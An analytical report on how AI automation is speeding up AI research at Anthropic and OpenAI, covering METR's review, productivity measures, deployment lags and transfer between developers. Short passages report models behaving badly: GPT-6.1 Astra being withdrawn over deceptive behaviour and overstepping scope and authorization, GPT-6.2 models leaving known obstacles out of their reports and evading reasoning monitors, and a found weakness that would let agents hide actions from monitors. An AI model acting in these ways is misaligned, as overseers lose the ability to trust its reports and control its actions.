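Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Zinner (2026) sets out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect two years of progress at the baseline pace within a single year, that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this doubling of the pace of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity.

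Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's uncertainty range is so wide that 1.97 and 2 are practically the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low on 15 July, but says the models may plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

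In a filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because only the later one depends on forecasts.

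Forecasts can give earlier warning than benchmark trends, which appear only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it happened. But the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. The announcement therefore adds little that outsiders can check. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, and Zinner reported a week later that more was still to come.

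### Why a doubled pace is not self-sustaining acceleration

Feedback can double the pace of software progress even when it fades, because Davidson's multiplier, 1 / (1 − R), equals 2 when the reproduction number R is 0.5. We can roughly estimate R from METR's figures if we assume, as Davidson does, that software and computing power each accounted for half of all progress before the acceleration.

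If total progress is 1.9 times as fast and the contribution of computing power has not changed, software must be improving 2.8 times as fast. That is an increase of 1.8, of which AI accounts for 80%, or 1.44. AI alone would have made software progress 2.44 times as fast, which corresponds to a reproduction number of 1 − 1 / 2.44 = 0.59.

| Acceleration of total progress | Pace of software progress | Part of that pace with AI as the only cause | Reproduction number |
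|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.48 | 0.32 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.44 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.76 |

The middle value is close to the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The agreement is encouraging but partly accidental, since both calculations depend on rough assumptions. The formula also can't produce a value above 1, because it describes a loop that has settled at a new pace. A loop above 1 would pass through 1.9 on the way to higher speeds and would look like a fading loop for a while. The table therefore shows that a fading loop could explain METR's result, but not that Anthropic's loop is fading.

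An evaluator would need to follow the pace for longer, and account for changes in inputs, to distinguish a one-time increase in pace from self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a laboratory advances 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If it then keeps advancing 19 points a year with the same growth in staff and computing power, the feedback has raised the pace once. If it advances 30 points and then 50, the case for self-sustaining acceleration is much stronger. A direct test would still require holding inputs constant, which no leading laboratory has reason to do.

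METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next twelve months, and some growth rates may already be rising again. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't compare it with Lambert's reasons for expecting friction.

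On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the delay. The postponement will make the next measurement harder to interpret, because if Anthropic's pace falls in 2027, the cause could be either weak feedback or the postponement.

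### Automation, code and self-reports

Anthropic's other figures measure the pace of research less directly. The most informative is probably its R&D Automation Index, which gives the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Unlike a count of code, the index covers whole pieces of work. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share doesn't measure the time saved. If the 26% used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, the same people can do 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much. If it consists of quick jobs that took 5% of their time, the gain is about 5%.

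In an internal test, Anthropic has each new model speed up the same kind of training code, which gives a cleaner comparison over a narrower range of work. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The task suits AI well because a program can measure the result within minutes or hours. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic reported all these figures itself and that nobody has audited them.

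The amount of code is a weaker measure of productivity. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code as in the years before. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. An engineer with an AI agent can write a long program where a short one would do, or build a tool that nobody would previously have spent a week building.

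Self-reports address productivity directly, but people are poor judges of it. In March, Anthropic staff reported a median fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, though the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, according to The Decoder. By October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

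The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, and METR considers it very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar problems with an earlier survey. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

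Even taken at face value, the polls do not clearly show that the feedback loop exceeds the threshold of about 15% more research effort per index point. If the newest model scores about 7 points higher than Mythos 5, which is four months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a doubling of productivity comes to about 10% per point. The gain would exceed the threshold only if the two models were less than about 5 points apart.

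The share of code written by AI is the most widely quoted figure but the least informative. Anthropic's leadership puts it above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included, compared with more than 80% of merged code. If Claude writes 400 lines and an engineer writes 100, Claude's share is 80% whether the work took a day or a month. The share also can't rise much further, so it will soon stop changing even if AI keeps getting more useful.

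### Why a company speeds up less than its staff

Suppose AI makes coding and data analysis four times as fast, and these tasks used to fill half of a researcher's week. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.625 of a week, so the researcher gets 1.6 times as much done. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If 1% more labour speeds up software progress by only 0.5%, software progress becomes √1.6, or about 1.26, times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress and computing power keeps growing as before, the company's overall progress speeds up by 13%. With a twelvefold speed-up on the same tasks, it speeds up by 18%.

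People also change what they do when a task becomes easier. A researcher who once tested the two best ideas of the week may now test ten. That is five times as many experiments, but eight of them test ideas that did not seem worth testing before. Some of these ideas will turn out well, as the Anthropic researcher who praised this way of working found, but on average they are probably worth less than the first two.

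Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic's present AI tools would meet it if the company were indifferent between keeping them and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring and without any AI. This speed-up would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models provide a gain this large, and says that evidence to the contrary would radically shorten his timelines.

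Under the same assumptions as above, a true fourfold acceleration of labour would make software progress twice as fast and total progress 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate requires a larger acceleration of labour. To make software progress 2.44 times as fast through labour alone, AI would have to accelerate labour sixfold, or about 3.6-fold if 1% more labour speeds up software progress by 0.7% instead of 0.5%.

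These requirements are high for tools that mostly assist people, so AI's contribution may be in the lower part of METR's range. The calculation also leaves out any computing power that AI may save, for example by finding faulty experiments early. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong.

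### What happens on real research tasks

OpenAI's records of its own research work make AI look less capable of working alone. Naam uses the updated records OpenAI published in November and a similar chart from Google DeepMind. He estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

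Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons on real work. Part of the difference was predictable, because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may need only a tenth of the time. If that accounts for a factor of ten, real work is still three to four times as hard for AI as expected from the benchmark.

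The slow growth of OpenAI's horizon is harder to interpret. The records cover tasks that researchers chose to give to AI, and they probably assign harder tasks as models improve. A 15-minute task in October may demand more judgement than a 15-minute task in January, so success could stay near 80% even if the models had improved. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

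Short horizons also conflict less with METR's assessment than they seem to. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions.

AI systems are particularly weak at tasks that require judgement. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design a useful evaluation. Newsroom America links this to reinforcement learning, which works well in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Success in choosing a new research direction is both, so AI could take over most of a project's coding while people still have to decide what to study and whether the findings have any value.

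## The time from a trained model to its use in organisations

While METR was studying Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company's researchers were already working with models that nobody outside could buy. Whether faster research also means faster spread depends on how long outsiders wait for such models and then take to benefit from them. This lag has three parts: from the end of training to the first release, from that release to general access, and from general access to productive use. Developers control most of the wait before general access, and researchers can date it fairly well from company announcements. The time from access to productive use depends mostly on customers and has to be inferred from surveys and studies of output.

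### From the end of training to general access

METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. None of them was on sale when METR published its report on 5 November, 97 to 127 days after Model 2 finished training. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If both are based on one of the three models, that model was released between nine days and a little over four months after its training ended.

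These figures cover only the wait so far, and some models never reach customers. METR's report includes a model from 2022 that is still unreleased. An average over released models excludes such cases and so understates the lag.

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and METR tested an early version that month, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model at the start of April but limited access to around 200 organisations, including government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026) reports. The public got a model of the same class about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 77.8% for Mythos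 Preview.

Organisations have waited much longer for the model's cybersecurity abilities. Fable 5 passed prompts on some sensitive topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement in September, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). In November organisations still had to apply for the less restricted version, though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had recently expanded the programmes that grant access. The lag for a single model can therefore be two months for ordinary programming and more than seven for finding security flaws.

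OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages too, but the stages were much closer together. On 3 September, OpenAI released it to some organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Most paying customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. People on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would not get it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

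| Model | Earliest known date | First outside users | General access for paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use by staff, March 2026 | Early April, around 200 organisations | None, but Fable 5 offered a similar level from 9 June |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | None by 5 November | None by 5 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 3 September, some cybersecurity customers | Planned for the following days |
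| GPT-6.1 Astra | – | None | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 17 November | 17 November |

Price can keep people from using a model that is formally available to them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, part of its cheaper line, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol outscores GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about one seventh of the cost. This is OpenAI's own test, and everyday tasks are not the hardest ones. But a customer who could not afford GPT-6 Astra waited only about eleven weeks for comparable help with such tasks.

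### Why a developer's own staff get the model first

A developer's own staff are convenient testers for a new model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations before the models' release that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such work exposes faults before customers encounter them and immediately benefits the company. Early access also speeds up research on the next model.

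An unreleased model is also harder to copy through distillation, because rivals need access to a model's outputs to train on them. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Serving the public also takes far more computing power than serving a laboratory. If 2,000 researchers each kept ten agents running all day, they would need 20,000 copies of the model. Five million subscribers who each used one agent for an hour a day would need about 208,000 copies on average, and more at busy times. Under the cautious assumptions used earlier, the chips from one very large training run could support about 290,000 copies, so the subscribers would use most of that capacity. Claude subscribers, for example, could use Fable 5 without an extra charge only until 22 June, and Anthropic said the model would become a standard part of subscriptions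 again once there was enough capacity.

Developers are also under strong pressure to release their models. technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes deployment as one of the main ways to justify the cost of training frontier models, and as a way for developers to learn how their models behave in real work. A withheld model also loses value when a competitor releases a better one. The competing models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out within days of each other.

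After a model is released, AI companies can still do more with it than outsiders can, because they have more computing power to run it. A laboratory can assign a thousand agents to a problem for a week, while a small firm may struggle to pay for ten. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in a discussion of METR's report, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have.

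### What safety requirements added in 2026

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity. For a model at the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, yet the company planned a staged release that would delay access for most paying customers by only days.

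GPT-6.1 Astra had a much longer delay. OpenAI scrapped its release in late September because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI says the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came out the same week.

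Reuters had reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra model. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the delay equals 0.7 to 1.8 points of progress. Subscribers to several paid plans and outside developers could use GPT-6.2 Astra from the first day, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), so the release was not staged.

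Some faults of the kind that had stopped GPT-6.1 remained after the extra weeks. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which thezvi summarises, both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The requirements evidently leave much to the judgement of OpenAI's managers, so they won't necessarily delay every model by the same amount.

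Organisations still wait longer for specialised security models. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. It said all approved customers in its most permissive security tier would get the model over the following weeks. On the same day it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in that tier, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, which left most of these customers one generation behind the first few. The general public had neither model.

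A delayed release makes customers wait, but the developer's own research can continue, whereas a pause in training slows work on the next model. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack. It paused again for eleven days in September, after one of its research models got onto the internet through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that on 1 October the company resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which means running frontier models inside the company. The September pause therefore also took the strongest models away from OpenAI's own researchers.

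The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the frontier's pace, stopping all progress for that long would have lost about one ECI point, but some work continued, such as OpenAI's smaller-scale training and testing in August.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack may slow its work more in the long run. It needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If that power comes from the same chips, the monitored models can do only 1 / 1.2, or 83%, of their previous work. But the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and a laboratory whose capacity grew at that rate would make up the loss in less than two months.

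There is less evidence on how much time evaluators get. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people had had six months to test GPT-4, while some testers of a later model had less than a week. METR also had limited time with Mythos Preview in March 2026. Its estimate of the model's time horizon had a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, though a shortage of long tasks also contributed to the uncertainty.

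Checking security fixes also takes time. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

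Safety work clearly made some customers wait longer in 2026 than developers had planned. The evidence that the lag was long by past standards is weaker. Model 2's lag had reached three to four months by early November, about half as long as GPT-4's, and most of the other releases have no public date for the end of training.

### Why a steady lag can leave outsiders further behind

The gap between a laboratory and its customers also equals the lag times the pace of progress. At 15 ECI points a year, a six-month lag leaves customers 7.5 points behind. If the pace doubles, the gap grows to 15 points unless the laboratory halves the lag to three months. A laboratory that speeds up its research but spends as long on testing as before will therefore leave its customers further behind, even though they wait no longer for each model.

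The gap equals the progress of the previous six months, so it takes six months to double. If the pace doubles on 1 January, the gap at the end of March consists of three months at the old pace and three at the new, or 3.75 + 7.5 = 11.25 points. It reaches 15 at the end of June. Until then, outsiders receive only models that date from before the change, so public releases keep improving at the old pace. Anyone who watched only those releases would notice the doubling six months late.

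Published assessments can also lead outsiders to underestimate how much AI development is accelerating. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A change in the lag can also look like a change in the pace of research. If v is a steady pace inside the laboratory and L is the lag in years, then:

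pace of public models = v × (1 − yearly change in L)

Suppose v is 15 points a year and the laboratory shortens its lag from six months to three over a year. L then falls by 0.25 years, and public models improve by 15 × 1.25 = 18.75 points. A chart of releases would show a 25% acceleration even though research had not sped up. If new safety tests instead lengthen the lag from three months to six, public models improve by only 11.25 points, and the chart would show a slowdown. To interpret such a chart for 2026, a reader would have to know whether the lag changed that year, and too few dates have been published to determine this.

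Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. Its recent releases have improved at a rate of 21 points a year, or 0.8 points in 14 days. If customers get the model on the same date as before, the wait reduces the advantage of Anthropic's researchers over them by 0.8 points. It also adds two weeks to the development cycle, which slows the feedback without delaying anyone outside the company.

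### From access to productive use

A firm whose software already connects to an AI developer's service can switch to a new model in minutes. Adopting AI for the first time and changing how people work to benefit from it both take much longer.

The share of US firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At its recent pace, the frontier gains about 9 ECI points in that time. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of use grow at a steady rate. The odds rose from 18/82 = 0.22 to 22/78 = 0.28, a continuous rate of 0.38 a year. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI after another 3.4 years. If the share instead rose by a constant six percentage points a year, it would take 4.7 years. Neither projection shows how long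 a particular model takes to reach firms, because a firm counts as a user whether it runs the latest agents or uses an old chatbot for emails.

Spending on AI has grown far faster than the number of users. Todd calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold in the part of 2026 he could measure. The share of US firms using AI grew at an annualised rate of about 1.35-fold. If those firms supplied all the revenue, the average user would be spending about six times as much as a year before. Consumers and firms abroad pay too, but the difference is so large that heavier use by existing customers probably explains much of it. The lag before productive use may therefore be short for a minority of organisations, such as software companies, and long for the typical firm.

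Large companies have adopted AI faster than the Census average, but with little visible effect on their profits. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies that were already scaling up agents in 2025 have had a year to benefit, so either the benefit takes more than a year to appear or it went mostly to companies that had already reported an effect. The survey question also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company whose gain rose from 1% of profit to 10% would be counted in the 37% both times.

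In software, where AI helps most, researchers can follow the work from the programmer to the user. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as the MIT Sloan School of Management reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. If the two figures describe the same developers, activity grew to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, so each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity. The elasticity of releases with respect to coding activity is then ln 1.3 / ln 2.8 ≈ 0.25, so 10% more coding activity yields roughly 2.5% more releases.

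Some of the extra work may have improved each release, which a count of releases would not measure. But if users had valued the improvement much, downloads should have risen more. Writing code was evidently only one limit on how much useful software reached people. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade others to install it.

Finished work can take months to reach users. For example, the developers of Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on, corrected the cause of a flaw in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. Months later, The Straits Times reports, OpenAI found that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. New versions came out only after OpenAI had disclosed this. Faster programming would not have brought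 the repair to users any sooner, because it had been ready since February.

### Whether institutions set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that such delays will persist. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption, and says that each has its own limits on speed. The paper argues that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change, so better models would not by themselves bring rapid economic change.

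Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much productivity from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and the flow of work around it instead of only replacing the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption further where mistakes can kill, and they argue that this caution is justified. Many hospitals used a program meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases.

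They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, but it assisted only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In the more recent figures, by contrast, the number of firms using AI grows slowly while spending grows fast. The growth in spending weakens the part of their argument that rests on light use, but the typical firm has not started using AI yet, which still fits their argument well.

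technologik makes a similar argument and applies it directly to recursive self-improvement. Laboratories may need less and less time for a given gain in capability, but the economy has its own bottlenecks in legal compliance, old computer systems and habits of work. Under Amdahl's law, a process in which 5% of the work still depends on human time can become at most twenty times as fast. The author expects the economy's ability to absorb AI to remain an important limit for some time, "although not forever".

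However, more capable systems can do part of the integration themselves. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI agents can rewrite the old software that makes them hard to adopt. The migrations that Anthropic's engineers completed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are examples, although Anthropic chose them and its engineers know the models unusually well. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra follows customers' templates and the conventions of their fields more closely, which would leave less for staff to adapt. OpenAI also offers a version configured for lawyers.

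GPT-6 Cyber provides a partial test of the reply. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. They also disclosed 304 critical findings in Linux, with proposed patches. The model has therefore taken over some of the work between finding a flaw and repairing it, which was the bottleneck in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Linux's maintainers still have to review the 304 patches, and the accepted ones then have to reach the computers that run Linux.

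How much agents can shorten adoption depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a firm needs nine months to put a new system to productive use: three to connect it to the firm's data and software, two to test it, and four for budget approval, legal review and staff training. If agents do the connecting and testing five times as fast, that work takes one month instead of five, and the total falls from nine months to five. This is close to the halving needed to offset a doubling in the pace of research. Further improvement in the agents can save at most one more month, unless the firm also changes how it approves systems and trains staff.

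New firms could avoid many of these steps because they have no old systems to replace. technologik compares this with the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which got around Western bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture. Those methods still took years of experimentation and dealings with regulators to reshape the industry. The example therefore supports the reply's claim that institutions can be bypassed, but also Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that change takes a long time.

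In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. The two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until much more general and capable systems exist, and that such systems would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed them soon. They still disagree mainly about how soon that could happen and how much today's systems already speed up adoption.

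Repeated measurements in the same organisations could settle the question for today's systems. Researchers could record when a firm got access to each new model and when it first changed a working process to use it. If institutions determine how quickly models are adopted, that interval should stay about the same from one generation of models to the next, and be longest in hospitals, banks and government offices. If AI can do much of the integration, the interval should shrink with each generation, even in organisations with old software and strict rules. A decrease only among software companies would be weak evidence, since their staff would find the new tools easiest to use in either case.

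Better still, a developer could run an experiment, giving an integration agent to a random half of the firms on a waiting list and ordinary technical support to the rest, then comparing how many months each group took to reach productive use. Separate records for technical work, approvals and training would show which part of the delay the agent removed. Developers already have the customers and data to do this. A large difference in approval times would be the hardest result for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain.

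## How improvements pass between developers

A bank or hospital can use an improved model, but another AI developer can also build on the improvement. If the original developer then learns something useful from the result, feedback can run between laboratories as well as within one.

### What each channel carries

Developers pick up improvements from one another in at least six ways.

| Channel | What passes | What the receiving developer still has to do |
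|---|---|---|
| Papers and published code | A method, often with evidence that it works | Make it work in its own system |
| Open-weight models | A finished model with all its abilities | Find the chips to run it, and work out how to train a better one |
| Distillation | Examples of a model's answers or reasoning in chosen fields | Train its own model on them |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including which ideas failed | Supply the data and chips to apply it |
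| Shared suppliers | Better chips, cloud services or tools, sold to every customer | Pay for them and adapt its software |
| Purchased access to a rival's model | Help with research for as long as the access lasts | Fit the model into its researchers' work |

The transformer, probably the largest single gain, reached other developers through a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, it accounts for most of the progress in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Papers rarely describe failures, though, so a researcher who changes jobs can save the new employer months of testing ideas that don't work.

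Purchased access has the quickest effect on research. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. This help starts when the programmers log in and stops when Anthropic closes the account. A distilled model takes longer to produce, but its developer can keep using it after losing access.

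Some developers distil with permission. The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs* reports that Amazon has certain rights to distil Anthropic's models for internal use, and that Apple has a similar arrangement with Google. Amazon also sells cloud computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI and has invested in both. If its engineers find a cheaper way to run one company's models, the other company may benefit too.

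### Combining the transfers in one number

Burtsev extends his model to several developers with a matrix, which is a square table of numbers. Each number is the further gain that one developer gets from a gain of 1 at another, after allowing for research getting harder. Suppose developers A and B each return 0.7 of a gain to themselves and 0.4 to the other:

| | From a gain of 1 at A | From a gain of 1 at B |
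|---|---|---|
| Further gain at A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Further gain at B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The two values of 0.7 are the developers' own reproduction numbers. Both are below 1, so a gain at either developer would fade if that developer worked alone.

Suppose A makes an improvement of size 1. In the next round, A gains 0.7 and B gains 0.4. In the round after that, A gains 0.7 × 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 × 0.4 back from B, for a total of 0.65, and B gains 0.56. The next table continues the calculation and compares it with two weaker connections. Each cell gives the gain at A, then the gain at B.

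| Round | 0.4 in both directions | 0.2 in both directions | 0.4 from A to B, nothing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 and 0.56 | 0.53 and 0.28 | 0.49 and 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.68 and 0.65 | 0.43 and 0.30 | 0.34 and 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.30 and 1.30 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.03 and 0.16 |

With transfers of 0.4 in both directions, the two developers' gains soon become almost equal, and each round then multiplies both by 1.1. This long-run factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which Burtsev uses as the network's reproduction number. It is above 1, so the pair amplifies gains, although neither developer would alone. With transfers of 0.2, the factor is 0.9 and the gains fade.

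If nothing comes back from B, the factor stays at 0.7 and the loop gets no stronger, however much A passes on. Over all rounds, including the original improvement, A gains 3.3 and B gains 4.4, so copying still more than doubles the total benefit.

When two developers return the same share s of a gain to themselves, the network's reproduction number is:

s + √(transfer from A to B × transfer from B to A)

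With s at 0.7 and a transfer of 0.4 from A to B, the transfer from B to A must be at least 0.225 for the pair to reach 1. The required transfers are smaller with more developers. Two developers need transfers of 0.3 in each direction, but three would need only 0.15 in each direction between each pair. This assumes that every developer contributes something different. If all three find the same improvement in the same month, they have little to teach one another.

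The numbers in the matrix refer to research productivity, so a copied skill counts only if it helps the receiver do research. An improvement in writing poems, for example, would not count. Burtsev also divides each transfer by the rate at which research is getting harder for the receiver. A developer behind the frontier usually has easier problems left to solve, so it can gain more from the same help.

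These figures are invented for illustration. The rough estimate of 0.56 for today's feedback can't simply replace the 0.7, because it is based on the growth of algorithmic efficiency across the industry, and some of that growth came from developers learning from one another. Adding transfers to that estimate would count part of their effect twice.

### Closed laboratories, an open ecosystem and global competition

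Burtsev simulates three networks, each with three developers. In the first, closed laboratories have strong internal feedback and exchange little. The leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, and the other two are below 1. In the second, an open ecosystem, all three are below 1 but learn a lot from one another. In the third, rival blocs spend more on research and share less, and do so unevenly. Each bloc is below 1, but the network as a whole starts at about 1.15.

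The table shows the time from 2026 until the first developer reaches Burtsev's illustrative thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. An effort of 1 is the level used in his single-developer simulations, and the delay is the cycle time.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
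| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

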